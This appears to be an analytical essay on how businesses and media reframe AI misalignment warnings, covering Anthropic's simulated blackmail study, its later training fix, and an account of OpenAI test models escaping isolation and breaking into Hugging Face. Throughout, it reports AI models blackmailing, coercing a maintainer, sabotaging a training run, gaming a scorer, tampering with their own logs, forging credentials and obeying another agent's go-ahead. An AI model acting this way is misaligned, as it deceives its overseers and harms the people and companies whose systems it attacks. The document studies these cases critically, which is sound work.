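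Of these conditions, the forced choice is the worst to leave out. Someone who hears only that a model in a simulated company resorted to blackmail will probably assume it could have complained to a manager but chose blackmail instead. Anthropic reported that models preferred ethical ways of reaching their goals when any were available.

Nolan's report handles this point well, quoting Anthropic's admission that it had forced models into binary choices and its remark that real deployments offer more alternatives. But she wrongly wrote that DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest blackmail rate, at 79%, when seven of the 16 models scored lower. Anthropic's presentation may explain the error, since the chart at the top of its post shows only five models and DeepSeek-R1 has the lowest rate among them. Anthropic also wrote that models "consistently chose harm over failure", which doesn't fit a model that blackmailed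 in 10% of runs.

DLA Piper kept more of the experimental conditions, including the control result, than anyone else in the group, but it changed the meaning of the finding. Anthropic treated the study as early evidence that safety training doesn't reliably prevent agents from choosing harm, while DLA Piper said it showed "a new source of ethical risk", comparable to bribery or false accounting by staff, which could leave a client liable. A law firm's clients need to know about that risk, and DLA Piper told them without distorting the experiment.

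DLA Piper also disputed Anthropic's statement that the models had calculated blackmail as the best route to their goals. According to the firm, a language model predicts the next piece of text from patterns in its training data, and it "isn't thinking in any human way" when it writes out its reasoning. On this view, a model in the blackmail scenario was playing the role of a rogue AI from science fiction.

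DLA Piper was right to distrust the models' written reasoning, and Anthropic had doubts about it too. But the fact that a model produces its output by predicting the next word doesn't settle whether that process amounts to planning, and Kyle would have received the same email either way. The firm was also inconsistent on this point, since the same note warns that humans are no longer the only ones who "may be tempted to stray" from the law. Clients who concluded that the models weren't really planning anything might worry less than the results justify, though the firm's advice on human approval and limited access should discourage that conclusion.

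### "Documented reality"

EM360Tech told its readers that agentic misalignment "isn't theoretical speculation but documented reality". This is defensible in the sense that researchers had documented the behaviour in a simulation, and such a result can be taken seriously before anyone is harmed. But after describing the simulation, EM360Tech moved straight to real workplaces, declaring that "meanwhile, across corporate America, a silent infiltration unfolds daily".

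The infiltration was shadow AI, the use of AI tools by employees without their employer's knowledge. An employee who pastes a customer list into a chatbot may cause a serious data leak, but the chatbot is doing what she asked, not acting against anyone's goals. Anthropic's study of blackmail by AI agents and figures on shadow AI are therefore not evidence for each other.

EM360Tech supported the passage with a run of statistics, most of them without a source:

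- **78% of knowledge workers routinely use third-party AI tools.** This looks like a garbled version of a real figure. Microsoft reported in 2024 that 75% of knowledge workers used AI at work at all. In a later webinar notice, Microsoft's *Preventing Data Leaks to Shadow AI* (2025), nearly 80% of users said that they brought their own tools. If EM360Tech took a share of AI users for a share of all knowledge workers, the right number would be nearer 60%.
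- **Ordinary breaches take 207 days to detect and contain, and AI-related ones take 290.** The first number conflicts with IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025), which put the average at 241 days and called it the lowest in nine years. The 207 days may cover detection alone. A December 2026 search did not find the origin of the 290.
- **Public AI platforms contributed to 42% of enterprise data leaks in 2024.** EM360Tech credited Microsoft Security Research, but the same search did not find the original.
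- **73% of large enterprises had an AI-related security incident in the past year, at an average of $4.8 million per breach.** EM360Tech named no source, and the search found none.

Even if the originals exist, the gap between 290 and 207 days doesn't support EM360Tech's conclusion that "AI-driven insider threats operate with enhanced stealth capabilities". An "AI-related" breach could be an employee's careless upload, and a slow investigation doesn't show that an AI was evading detection. EM360Tech then recommended remedies including AI-powered insider-risk platforms and data-loss prevention tools that scan what staff type into chatbots. Those tools may well catch the customer list, but it is much less clear that they would stop an agent that is allowed to read and send email.

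In a second EM360Tech article, Katie Baker kept the conditions but still overstated the result. She described the company and the executive as fictional and explained that the models turned to harm when they had no ethical option. She then wrote that the study "proves employing AI agents puts organisations at risk" of espionage, leaks or sabotage. The study supports some concern about agents with sensitive access, but it showed only that such harm is possible, and "proves" makes it sound like an established danger to every employer.

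### Who chose the "insider threat" comparison

The comparison between misaligned models and insider threats came from Anthropic, not from the security vendors that already had products for insider threats. Anthropic subtitled its alignment study "How LLMs could be insider threats" and likened a misaligned model to a trusted coworker who begins to act against the company.

The comparison is apt in one respect, because an agent, like an employee, already has legitimate access, so defences against outsiders don't stop it. The comparison also gives a security team something practical to do. Anthropic suggested human approval for irreversible actions, need-to-know limits on information, and caution in giving models strong goals. DLA Piper's three recommendations are almost the same.

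Anthropic also wanted the results to be memorable. A member of its alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus, in a remark that the programmer Willison (2026) posted, that the purpose of the blackmail exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results visceral enough to reach people who had never thought about misalignment. This doesn't make the findings less true, but a story about an affair and a 5 p.m. deadline was always going to spread further than the paragraph on limitations, and Anthropic bears some responsibility for that.

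Later writers mostly strengthened Anthropic's comparison of AI models to insider threats. Anthropic had said that models *could* be insider threats, and that such cases were rare among humans and, for now, among AI systems. DLA Piper used the subtitle "When AI becomes the insider threat". EM360Tech told readers that AI had already transformed the insider-threat landscape.

Academic writers also use the phrase, but with a different meaning. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls the analogy to human insiders "precise" and defines an agentic insider threat as an agent that passes every test before deployment and misbehaves only afterwards. By this definition, no pre-deployment test can detect one, and the models in Anthropic's study wouldn't qualify because they misbehaved in a test.

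The comparison between a misaligned agent and a dishonest employee is weakest on causes. A company can replace a dishonest employee with an honest one, but restarting a misaligned agent brings back the same model with the same training. Limiting the agent's access reduces the damage it can do, but correcting its behaviour is mostly the developer's job. Anthropic therefore asked the labs for more safety research and for public disclosure of how they test for these risks. None of the four retellings included the request for disclosure. Their readers were AI customers, so it was natural to keep the advice for customers, but anyone who read only these versions would think that preventing misalignment was their own job.

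### The explanation and the fix

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considered three explanations for why Claude had resorted to blackmail. Training meant to make the model well behaved might have accidentally rewarded the wrong thing, training in other skills might have had a bad side effect, or the safety training might have left a gap. Anthropic thought the gap was the main cause. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat conversations in which the model used no tools, so it had not covered a situation where the model had an email account and faced a crisis.

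The researchers argued that in such cases a model falls back on the text it was first trained on, treating the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaving as an AI in that story would. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this account. The researchers thought the model had "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction.

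The explanation therefore has two parts. Stories supplied the behaviour, and Anthropic's training failed to remove it. The headlines kept the stories:

- Euronews: Leistner (2026), in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*
- The Next Web: The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026)
- Ars Technica: Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026)

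Gadget Review narrowed the culprit to Hollywood, although Anthropic had written of internet text and science fiction stories in general.

Anthropic had encouraged this too. In a post on X, it called internet text that portrays AI as evil "the original source of the behavior", and only then added that its own later training had made the behavior neither worse nor better. In *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason*, on the technology site Futurism, Vermes quoted both sentences and accused the company of blaming humanity instead of taking responsibility. That criticism is fair to the post but less fair to the technical paper, which attributed the behavior mainly to Anthropic's training. Vermes also wrote that Claude had blackmailed "a human user", but that person was fictional.

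Anthropic found that teaching the model the right answer was not enough. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations much like the test. Its rate of misbehaviour, averaged over three tests including blackmail, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. A far smaller set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, worked equally well. This result was more encouraging because those conversations were so unlike the test that the model could hardly have learned to recognise the test from them.

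Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for the public, reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had achieved a perfect score on the evaluation, meaning that none of them ever resorted to blackmail in it. Leistner told Euronews readers that later models "never" blackmailed anyone anymore, leaving out that the result applied only to the evaluation.

In 2025, dropping conditions had mostly made Claude sound more dangerous, but here it made Claude sound safer. The omission matters because Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, yet it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training. A perfect score can mean that a model has learned to behave well or that it has learned this test. The score is better evidence of good behavior for the later models,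 which Anthropic did not train on such scenarios. Even so, Anthropic called the alignment of highly intelligent models "still an unsolved problem" and said that its audits could not yet rule out catastrophic actions by Claude.

Goltsev's summary had a similar weakness. It put "over 95%" beside a reduction to "roughly 3%", as though the rate had fallen from the first figure to the second. The reduction was from 22%, in an experiment on a single model.

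The Next Web qualified its headline in the text. It said that the tests were deliberately constrained, that the 96% was "not a real-world prevalence rate" and that Anthropic had not seen the behaviour in actual deployment. It also questioned whether stories were the complete explanation. All of this fit into an article for a general audience, though a reader who saw only the headline would have missed it.

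### When a condition goes out of date

The statement that nobody knew of a real case was accurate in June 2025, but it now needs qualifying. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) described what they called a real-world warning sign. A volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, had rejected code from an autonomous agent known as MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. The case involved no secret affair, but it was close to what Anthropic had simulated, because an agent met an obstacle and tried to coerce the person responsible.

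Lynch and colleagues also reported new failures in simulations. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered an AI training run in 11 of 20 attempts, while ten other models did nothing similar in a combined 200 attempts. The researchers cautioned that 20 runs are too few to rank models. They had also searched for scenarios that would make particular models fail, so a low failure rate might only mean that they hadn't found one that worked on that model. Anyone retelling these results would need to keep those conditions, and would now also need to give the date of the old reassurance about real deployments.

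## Reframing: how loss of control became a matter of visibility and access

Reframing a warning means describing its danger as a more familiar problem with different causes and remedies. A retelling can credit the right people and keep every condition in the original warning, yet still leave readers thinking about a different danger.

The idea of framing comes from communication research. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, wrote that to frame something is to make selected aspects of it more noticeable, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. His example was American news coverage during the Cold War. Reporters treated certain foreign civil wars as a problem, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned their aggression and favoured American support for the other side.

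Entman thought that what a writer leaves out can matter as much as what goes in. He cited an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. In one version, 72% chose a programme that would save 200 people for certain over a gamble on saving everybody. Only 22% chose the same programme when told that 400 people would die under it. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text doesn't prove that it influenced anyone.

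Retellings of AI warnings reframe them in three main ways. Suppose an engineer warns that a dam may collapse because its foundations are weak:

- **Substitution.** The local paper explains that the real danger is the town's leaking pipes. The dam has dropped out of the story.
- **Narrowing.** A company that makes sirens explains that the dam's warning siren is too quiet. This may be true, and a louder siren could save lives, but one part of the danger now stands for the whole, and the foundations are still weak.
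- **Addition.** The town council discusses the foundations and the pipes.

Reframing a warning does the least harm when it only adds other risks, as long as people still hear the original concern. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety did this himself when he named misinformation as an immediate risk alongside extinction.

### Extinction replaced by bias, privacy and security

Business coverage of the 2023 warnings often substituted other dangers for the ones in the warnings. TechTarget's *AI existential risk*, a feature for corporate technology buyers, examined what enterprises should make of warnings that AI threatens humanity. It first described the warnings, including machines that outwit people and terrorists who use AI to make weapons. It then reported the view that such talk distracts companies from likelier dangers such as bias, hallucinations, privacy risks and security breaches,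 and devoted most of its remaining space to dangers of that kind.

Several executives it quoted talked about problems close to their own line of work. Andrew Pery of Abbyy, an automation company, discussed the jobs automation could destroy. Nick Amabile, who runs the data consultancy DAS42, recommended better data governance and suggested that companies extend their existing data-security tools to AI. Kimberly Nevala of the analytics company SAS offered a sensible list of questions about how a system might fail or be misused. She also said that tackling existential risks would require addressing the dangers of systems already in use, but she did not explain how addressing those dangers would lead to tackling existential risks.

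The oddest substitution came from an academic, Brian Green of Santa Clara University, who kept the term "existential risk" but applied it to different dangers. He distinguished between risks that come from AI itself and risks that come from people using it. He then said the realistic existential risks were more mundane, such as content that distracts people from important issues and marketing that sells them harmful products. Since both were already happening, he concluded that this existential risk was "100% real".

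TechTarget's feature suggested scoring each risk by its probability and severity, as security teams do. That method should have kept extinction on the list, because extinction would get the highest severity score however low its probability, but nobody in the feature scored it. The feature also called OpenAI an advocate of the pause, although OpenAI was one of the labs the pause letter was aimed at.

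Some companies that build models for business customers made similar arguments. Fortune (2023) quoted Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, as saying that fears of extinction distracted people from "real risks with this technology". Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted regulators to focus on actionable harms instead of unlikely hypotheticals, according to TheStreet's *IBM exec explains the difference between it and prominent AI competitors*. In *Existential Risk?*, Andrew Ng, founder of the training company DeepLearning.AI, quoted the extinction statement and replied that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction, though he named bias among its actual risks.

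Ng disagreed with the warning without distorting it. His readers could see what the signatories had said and that he thought they were wrong, though he respected some of them. Substituting one danger for another misleads readers when they can't tell that the subject has changed, or when the writer offers a remedy for one danger as an answer to the other.

IBM's proposal shows why the difference between remedies matters. In written answers to the US Senate, IBM (2023) recommended "precision regulation", with different rules for different applications and guidance on risky end uses. Such rules suit a biased hiring tool, because the harm occurs when an employer uses it. They don't obviously cover a model that causes harm while its developer is still testing it, before it has an application or an end user. IBM also wanted rules to apply to whoever was best placed to fix a problem, which for a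 misaligned model would usually be its developer.

Green also made the best argument for starting with familiar harms. He told TechTarget that big problems are easier to solve later, after some practice on present ones. This is plausible for some harms. A hiring tool that learns to copy past discrimination and an agent that learns to cheat on its task have both learned something their designers didn't want, so work on one might help with the other. The argument is less plausible for privacy, since a company could encrypt every customer record and learn nothing about controlling a capable agent.

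Like business writers, the news media generally gave extinction little attention. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of news media in 27 countries, found that existential risks made up a small part of AI coverage, behind societal, legal, cognitive and content-safety risks. The emphasis also varied with outlets' politics. According to *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), right-leaning outlets that covered failures of AI safety concentrated on mass harm, extinction and loss of control. Neither study examined the business press separately, so it isn't clear whether trade publications replaced these risks with other concerns more often than newspapers did.

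A company with a product to sell can also distinguish existential risks from other AI risks. Adriano Koshiyama, co-chief executive of Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software, wrote *AI's existential risks* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) after a customer asked him for a presentation on the subject. He put existential risks "in a different category" from bias, privacy and economic disruption, and traced them to systems that pursue objectives out of line with human values at scales beyond human control. Someone who read only his article would have a fair idea of what the warnings were about.

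Koshiyama's remedies fit the danger less well. He advised chief information officers to invest in transparent AI, adopt AI governance, lobby for sensible regulation and set up a kill switch. But he had written that ordinary oversight might become obsolete once AI can rapidly improve itself, and a kill switch in one company's data centre would do nothing about a superintelligence running in another's. He included the original danger in his definition, but in his advice he treated it mostly as a question of good governance.

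### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an actual incident gave companies a more concrete case to explain. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, using a problem set called ExploitGym. To measure their full ability, it ran them without the safeguards on its public products. It meant to keep them off the internet and, in most cases, isolated from one another. The models got around both restrictions, communicated through an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

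The first public account came from the victim, Hugging Face. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system, though the company did not yet know whose it was. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models. It reported the matter to law enforcement and said the intrusion matched the "agentic attacker" that the industry had been predicting. It advised defenders to treat uploaded data and models as a route for attack, use AI in defence, and have a capable model ready on their own servers. It had learned the need for such a model when commercial models refused to analyse records of the attack because the material looked malicious.

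Hugging Face reasonably treated the incident as a cyberattack, given what it knew. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as the intruders but mostly kept the same framing. It said the models had been "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal, and its primary lesson was that security and safety must keep pace with capabilities. It said it was strengthening containment, monitoring, access controls and its evaluation practices. It briefly mentioned the need for better alignment, alongside cyber protections and monitoring. The narrowing to security therefore began with OpenAI, much as the insider-threat comparison had begun with Anthropic.

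OpenAI's second account was franker about alignment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, called the models' actions misaligned and the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control. It blamed four patterns of behaviour:

- cheating to earn a reward
- persisting with tasks that looked impossible
- communicating without authorisation
- taking on other agents' goals

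Of the 898 problems, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board.

On the same day, two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 that took part in the attack, as Forlini reported for Fortune in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). They also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, which corrected the popular story that they broke in to steal the answers. The agents could already produce an answer to any problem without solving it properly, but they expected the scorer to detect this. According to OpenAI, the scorer it was using never checked for this, so the break-in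 didn't improve the agents' scores.

The claim that the models pursued an aim nobody gave them is therefore only partly right. OpenAI had told them to solve the problems. Most of the agents involved were instead trying to get a passing score, and some gave up on their own problems to collect access and credentials for the group. No human had asked them to do either, or to attack another company. Other agents read the message board and refused to join in, and one wrote that the others' actions were "clearly unethical".

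### The lessons six companies drew

General news reports tended to stress the models' behaviour. For example, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) described the model as "rogue", a word OpenAI's post did not use. Companies writing for security teams and technology buyers focused more on what their readers should do next.

Parhar (2026) wrote *Why the OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Changes the Conversation on Agentic AI Security* for Entrust, which sells identity and security products. Rapid7 and Zenity, also security vendors, published longer explanations, *What Happened Between OpenAI and Hugging Face?* (2026) and *Refused at the Worst Moment* (2026). The other three pieces came from analyst firms. Montenegro and Ashley (2026) wrote *So This Is How AIs Attack* for the Futurum Group, Forrester published a post for its clients, and Constellation Research published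 the shortest piece, *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. All six relied on what OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed in July, so they shouldn't be faulted for not knowing what the August reports found.

| Source | Main lesson | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Parhar, for Entrust | Agents need identities and explicit authorisation | A cryptographic "passport" for each agent and a short-lived permission for each important action |
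| Rapid7 | AI systems are part of the software supply chain, and attacks now move at machine speed | Layered isolation, minimal access, faster detection with AI |
| Zenity | Safety filters can block defenders, and monitoring single actions misses the pattern | A private model in reserve, minimal access, monitoring whole sequences of actions |
| Forrester | Agents can pursue authorised goals by unauthorised means | Seven controls under its own AEGIS framework |
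| Montenegro and Ashley, for Futurum | Nobody checks whether an agent stays within its authority as it works, and OpenAI's containment failed | Human approval before agents change anything, real isolation for dangerous tests |
| Constellation Research | People can't see enough of what agents do | Better visibility, without which a kill switch would be little use |

Retellings also often added material. Willing (2026), in *Security Industry Warns OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Marks Beginning of the ‘Auto-Hacking’ Era*, explained the incident to people who run customer service and pointed out that their AI agents increasingly have access to customer records and payment systems. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) included a survey by the vendor AvePoint, in which 88% of organisations reported at least one security incident related to agents in the past year. SecureWorld warned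 readers that AvePoint had a commercial interest in the figure. Such incidents could also be far more ordinary than a break-in by a model that nobody was directing.

### Whether the lessons were true

Most of the lessons were accurate, though limited. The models used stolen credentials and got in through systems that process users' uploads, and OpenAI's containment failed. The August reports further supported some of the lessons. Constellation Research was right that visibility was poor, since OpenAI didn't know about the break-in until a week after it happened, although one of its teams had noticed agents using a message board in late May. Parhar had warned against letting an agent "write its own diary", and METR and Redwood found that agents had tampered with the logs of their own actions.

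Zenity's lesson about safety filters is also true, but it concerns the response to the attack. Hugging Face's investigation was harder because commercial models refused to read the attack records. Those models didn't help cause the attack, and a better filter for defenders wouldn't have prevented it.

Zenity overstated its other point. It claimed that none of the more than 17,000 recorded actions broke the rules, because only the sequence was a crime. Many of the steps probably did look innocent on their own. But Zenity's own account included the use of stolen credentials and the exploitation of unknown flaws in another company's systems, and probably no security policy permits either. The facts therefore support monitoring sequences of actions less strongly than Zenity's claim suggests.

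Roey Eliyahu, chief executive of Salt Security, made a worse error in comments that Willing published. OpenAI had deliberately switched off its production filters for the test, but Eliyahu said that safety filters had proved inadequate because the model circumvented them, and that the industry should have concentrated on what agents do instead of on securing the model. Because the filters were off, the incident provides very little evidence of how well they work, and Eliyahu's argument for moving attention away from the model loses much of its support.

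### What became of the models' own conduct

Most of the six described the models' conduct fairly well. Parhar wrote that the models broke in "not because anyone told them to". Zenity rejected the label "goal hijack", a standard category for attacks on agents, because nobody had hijacked this agent's goal. Montenegro and Ashley described how an agent assumes that each new step falls within its original instructions, with nothing to check the assumption. Rapid7 said that a model optimised to solve a security task may find paths its testers never intended. The exception was Constellation Research, which told readers that an agent had escaped and "wreaked havoc" for four and a half days, but not what it was trying to do.

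Forrester came closest to naming the underlying problem. Its phrase about authorised goals and unauthorised means describes a gap between what people ask for and what they want, which is a large part of what alignment researchers study. Forrester compared the incident to a 2025 demonstration by Palisade Research in which an OpenAI model, told to win at chess against a strong program, altered the game's files instead of outplaying its opponent. Forrester also wrote that the models had "stayed locked on the benchmark", but the August findings showed that some had drifted away from it to work for the group, which complicates the phrase about authorised goals.

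Forrester also listed "goal and intent hijacking" among the characteristics the models had shown. In July there was no evidence of this, and Zenity's reading was better. In August it turned out that agents had sometimes taken on goals from one another. In one case, an agent hesitated because an action looked unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted the word "GO". Forrester's category fits this behaviour, though no outside attacker was involved.

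Another kind of reframing is to say what the incident was not. Alexander Leslie of Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence company, told Willing that this was not a model "spontaneously developing malicious intent". He was right, and he also said clearly that the models had exceeded the limits of the test. But Willing put Leslie's comments under a heading that called the incident a capability milestone and "not an AI gone rogue". Readers could easily take the absence of malice to mean that nothing was wrong with the models' aims. A model can be misaligned without malice, as the refund agent is when it learns to close requests unread.

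The companies changed the warnings more when they moved from describing the problem to proposing remedies. Parhar first described models that nobody had instructed, but within a few paragraphs was describing "an identity and authorization problem". Rapid7 concluded that models with more freedom need stricter containment. None of the six recommended training models to behave differently, although OpenAI's July post had mentioned alignment. Forrester came closest by treating test design as a security control. It argued that a test encourages a model to look for unintended paths if it rewards success and never penalises the model for crossing a boundary.

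The narrowing is easy to miss when the companies use the same words as the developer. Rapid7 opened by saying the incident landed "like a warning shot" for people thinking about frontier AI and cybersecurity research. A month later, OpenAI used the same expression for the possibility of losing control of AI systems. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the independent investigators called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". A security manager could agree with all three statements and think they were about the speed of cyberattacks.

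### Whether the remedies would hold against a more capable model

Some remedies rely more than others on the model being unable to defeat them, and isolation relies on this heavily. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment that failed, but the models got out through flaws nobody knew about, and a more capable model would presumably find more. Montenegro and Ashley propose cutting dangerous tests off from outside networks completely, which relies less on the model's limits because it leaves no connection to exploit. This is practical for a laboratory test, but less so for a company's working agent, which is useful because it can reach email, files and other systems.

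Parhar admitted that Entrust's product would not have stopped the escape. He argued that it would limit what an escaped agent could do next, because important systems would refuse any action without proof of human authorisation. Such a check could catch cases like the agent that accepted "GO" from another agent. But his claim that an agent can't escape cryptographic verification is too strong, because during the incident agents obtained a signing key inside OpenAI's own network and forged administrator credentials. Entrust proposes to anchor its keys in special hardware, which should make this harder, but a capable model could still look for systems that don't perform the check or persuade a person to approve the action.

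OpenAI already had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but hadn't run it on these tests. OpenAI calculated that the current version of this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably a little optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring methods after studying this incident. This kind of monitoring also works only while models write down what they are doing. These agents often did so openly, even as they tampered with records to deceive the scorer, but a more capable model might also hide its plans from the monitor.

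Rapid7 and several others recommended faster detection, but there is no obvious point at which detection would be fast enough. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct in hours what would usually have taken days, and it contained the intrusion. But if attacking models keep improving, the defenders' models have to improve at least as quickly, and someone has to decide how much to trust those models too.

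Alignment training, the remedy that the retellings left out, isn't guaranteed to work either. OpenAI says that it finds and fixes most of the ways its models learn to cheat, but misses some as models and tasks become more complex. It is now training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. If that works, models will try to get past the other defences less often, which stronger access controls alone would not achieve.

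### What customers can control

The security companies have good reason to focus on visibility and access. The head of security at a bank can't retrain an OpenAI model, but she can decide which systems an agent may use, who must approve a payment and how quickly somebody will notice if the agent misbehaves. In a survey that Montenegro and Ashley cited, 56% of respondents agreed that they lacked the technical ability to detect or contain a compromised agent operating at machine speed. An article that explained reward hacking well but didn't mention permissions would be of little use to them.

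Access limits also reduce harm whatever the cause. An agent that can't send money can't send it to the wrong person, whether a thief has tricked it or it has found a bad way to meet its targets. Nathaniel Jones of the security vendor Darktrace addressed both the agent's behaviour and the limits on it when he spoke to Willing. He said the incident challenged the assumption that a legitimate goal produces legitimate behaviour. He argued that developers should therefore define which methods are unacceptable, and that the surrounding systems should enforce those limits instead of relying on the model to follow them.

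OpenAI's evidence supports him. When it gave the models the instructions and surrounding software from the public version of ChatGPT, their tendency to compromise infrastructure in its tests could fall by more than a hundredfold. OpenAI did not retrain the models, so what surrounds a model matters. A hundredfold reduction still leaves some risk when a company runs many agents. One per cent of the 700 agents that joined the attack would be seven, and the agents in that attack shared what they found.

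The defence doesn't explain as well why the developer was left out, because customers also control what they buy. Forrester told its clients to examine how AI vendors reduce safeguards, isolate models and disclose incidents. Montenegro and Ashley wrote that frontier labs don't take security seriously enough when they test dangerous capabilities, and that they would press both labs and buyers on containment and on the safety of such tests. Both passed some of the responsibility back to the companies that train the models, although the improvements they asked for were in security. None of the six suggested asking a developer how often its model oversteps its instructions when it can't finish a task. OpenAI has since built a test that measures something close to this, so a large customer could reasonably ask to see the results.

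## Shifting terms: what "alignment" and "safety" mean in company writing

A warning can change meaning even when its wording stays the same. Suppose a developer warns that its models may be misaligned, meaning that they could pursue goals nobody gave them. A software company then tells customers that its chatbot is aligned, meaning that it is polite and follows the refund policy. Each uses the word correctly by its own definition, but a customer who has read both could easily think the software company has solved the problem the developer was worried about.

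### Words with a narrow and a broad sense

Polysemy means that one word has several related senses, and it is usually innocent. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) calls it strategic when a speaker benefits because different audiences understand the word differently. The speaker doesn't have to plan this, as long as the misunderstanding is foreseeable and funders, customers or the press reward it. The paper's term for the version found in AI is "glosslighting", in which a writer uses a familiar word in a special technical sense, readers supply the everyday associations, and the writer can fall back on the technical sense if anyone objects.

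LaCroix and colleagues give "agent" as one example. In everyday speech, an agent acts on its own initiative and may be to blame for what it does. In software, an agent is a program that sends a task to a language model, reads the reply, runs any tool the reply calls for, and repeats this until it meets a stopping condition. Google describes its agents as having "a level of autonomy to make decisions, learn, and adapt", which sounds much more like the everyday sense. LaCroix and colleagues accept that "agent" has a long technical history in fields such as robotics, but they object to what happens when the word reaches people who don't know that history.

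To the public and policymakers, "alignment" suggests harmony between AI and human values, but developers usually measure something narrower, such as how well a model's answers match the preferences of the people rating them. A company can therefore report progress on the narrower measure and let its readers take it as a promise about values.

The paper cites examples from research papers, product pages and headlines as evidence. LaCroix and colleagues did not test how readers understand the words, so they show that the ambiguity exists but not how many people it misleads. They are also sceptical of catastrophic warnings and think that words like "agent" feed speculation about superintelligence.

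They propose plainer language, but it has problems of its own. They suggest describing an agent as a model in "a control loop with memory, tools, and a task-selection policy". That accurately describes the agents that attacked Hugging Face, where Luccioni works, but it doesn't explain why anyone would worry about them. They also suggest that misalignment could be called a software bug or design defect. "Defect" usefully places responsibility on the developer. But "bug" suggests a faulty line of code that a programmer can find and fix, whereas Anthropic traced Claude's blackmail mainly to a gap in its training.

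### How companies define alignment and safety

LaCroix and colleagues mostly describe words that overstate what the technology does. But on company pages about alignment, a word that researchers use for a large danger often comes to mean a smaller one.

The narrowest definition in this group is in Fin's *Alignment*, a glossary entry from a company that sells AI for customer service. It first defines alignment broadly, in terms of human intentions, values and goals, then says that in customer service it means giving answers that match "company policies, brand voice, and customer expectations" and avoiding harmful behaviour. Its examples of misalignment are an accurate answer in the wrong context, a breach of policy and text that doesn't suit the brand. It does not mention systems pursuing unintended goals, such as an agent that learns to close refund requests without reading them but still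 writes in the brand's voice.

Salesforce takes a similar approach to safety. Its principles for AI agents call for testing to reduce "toxic responses or unsafe actions", and it lists safeguards including toxicity detection and instructions that limit what the model writes. An unsafe action could result from an unintended goal, but Salesforce doesn't mention this. Its other principles restrict which tools an agent can use and keep people responsible for important decisions, which should help whatever causes an unsafe action.

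Forrester's *Trusted AI Begins And Ends With Alignment* describes "inner misalignment", in which a system learns subgoals during training that diverge from the goal its designers intended. This is close to what the warnings are about, but Forrester leaves unintended goals out of its main definition of alignment. It recommends "align by design", which means building AI that meets business goals and follows "company values, standards, and guidelines", and the catastrophe it mentions is "catastrophic business failure". It also counts deliberate manipulation by bad actors as misalignment, although that is a security problem with different remedies.

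Forrester's *AI Alignment* quotes Stuart Russell's remark that machines' limited abilities once shielded people from "potentially catastrophic consequences". It then gives much the same definition of alignment, based on company guidelines, which were not what Russell had in mind. It warns only later that agents could become deceptive or pursue unforeseen goals. Forrester's *Gone Rogue?* asks more directly what would stop a model that decides it must avoid being shut down in order to finish a task.

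IBM's main explainer, *What is AI alignment?* (Jonker and Gomstyn, 2024), has the same weakness. It defines alignment as encoding human values and goals into models to make them "as helpful, safe and reliable as possible". Its first example is a chatbot that refuses to explain how to build a weapon. It later describes an OpenAI agent that was supposed to win a boat race but learned to circle a lagoon, hitting targets for points, and discusses whether a superintelligence with the wrong goal could threaten all life. The full article, which IBM updated in February 2026, clearly covers unintended goals.

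IBM also has a separate word for work on the larger danger. In *What is superalignment?*, Jonker and McGrath use "superalignment" to mean the control of superintelligence. They say that because superintelligence is still hypothetical, current alignment work mostly aims to make today's models helpful, safe and reliable. This division leaves no obvious place for the models that broke into Hugging Face, which were not superintelligent but did something more serious than "unreliable" suggests.

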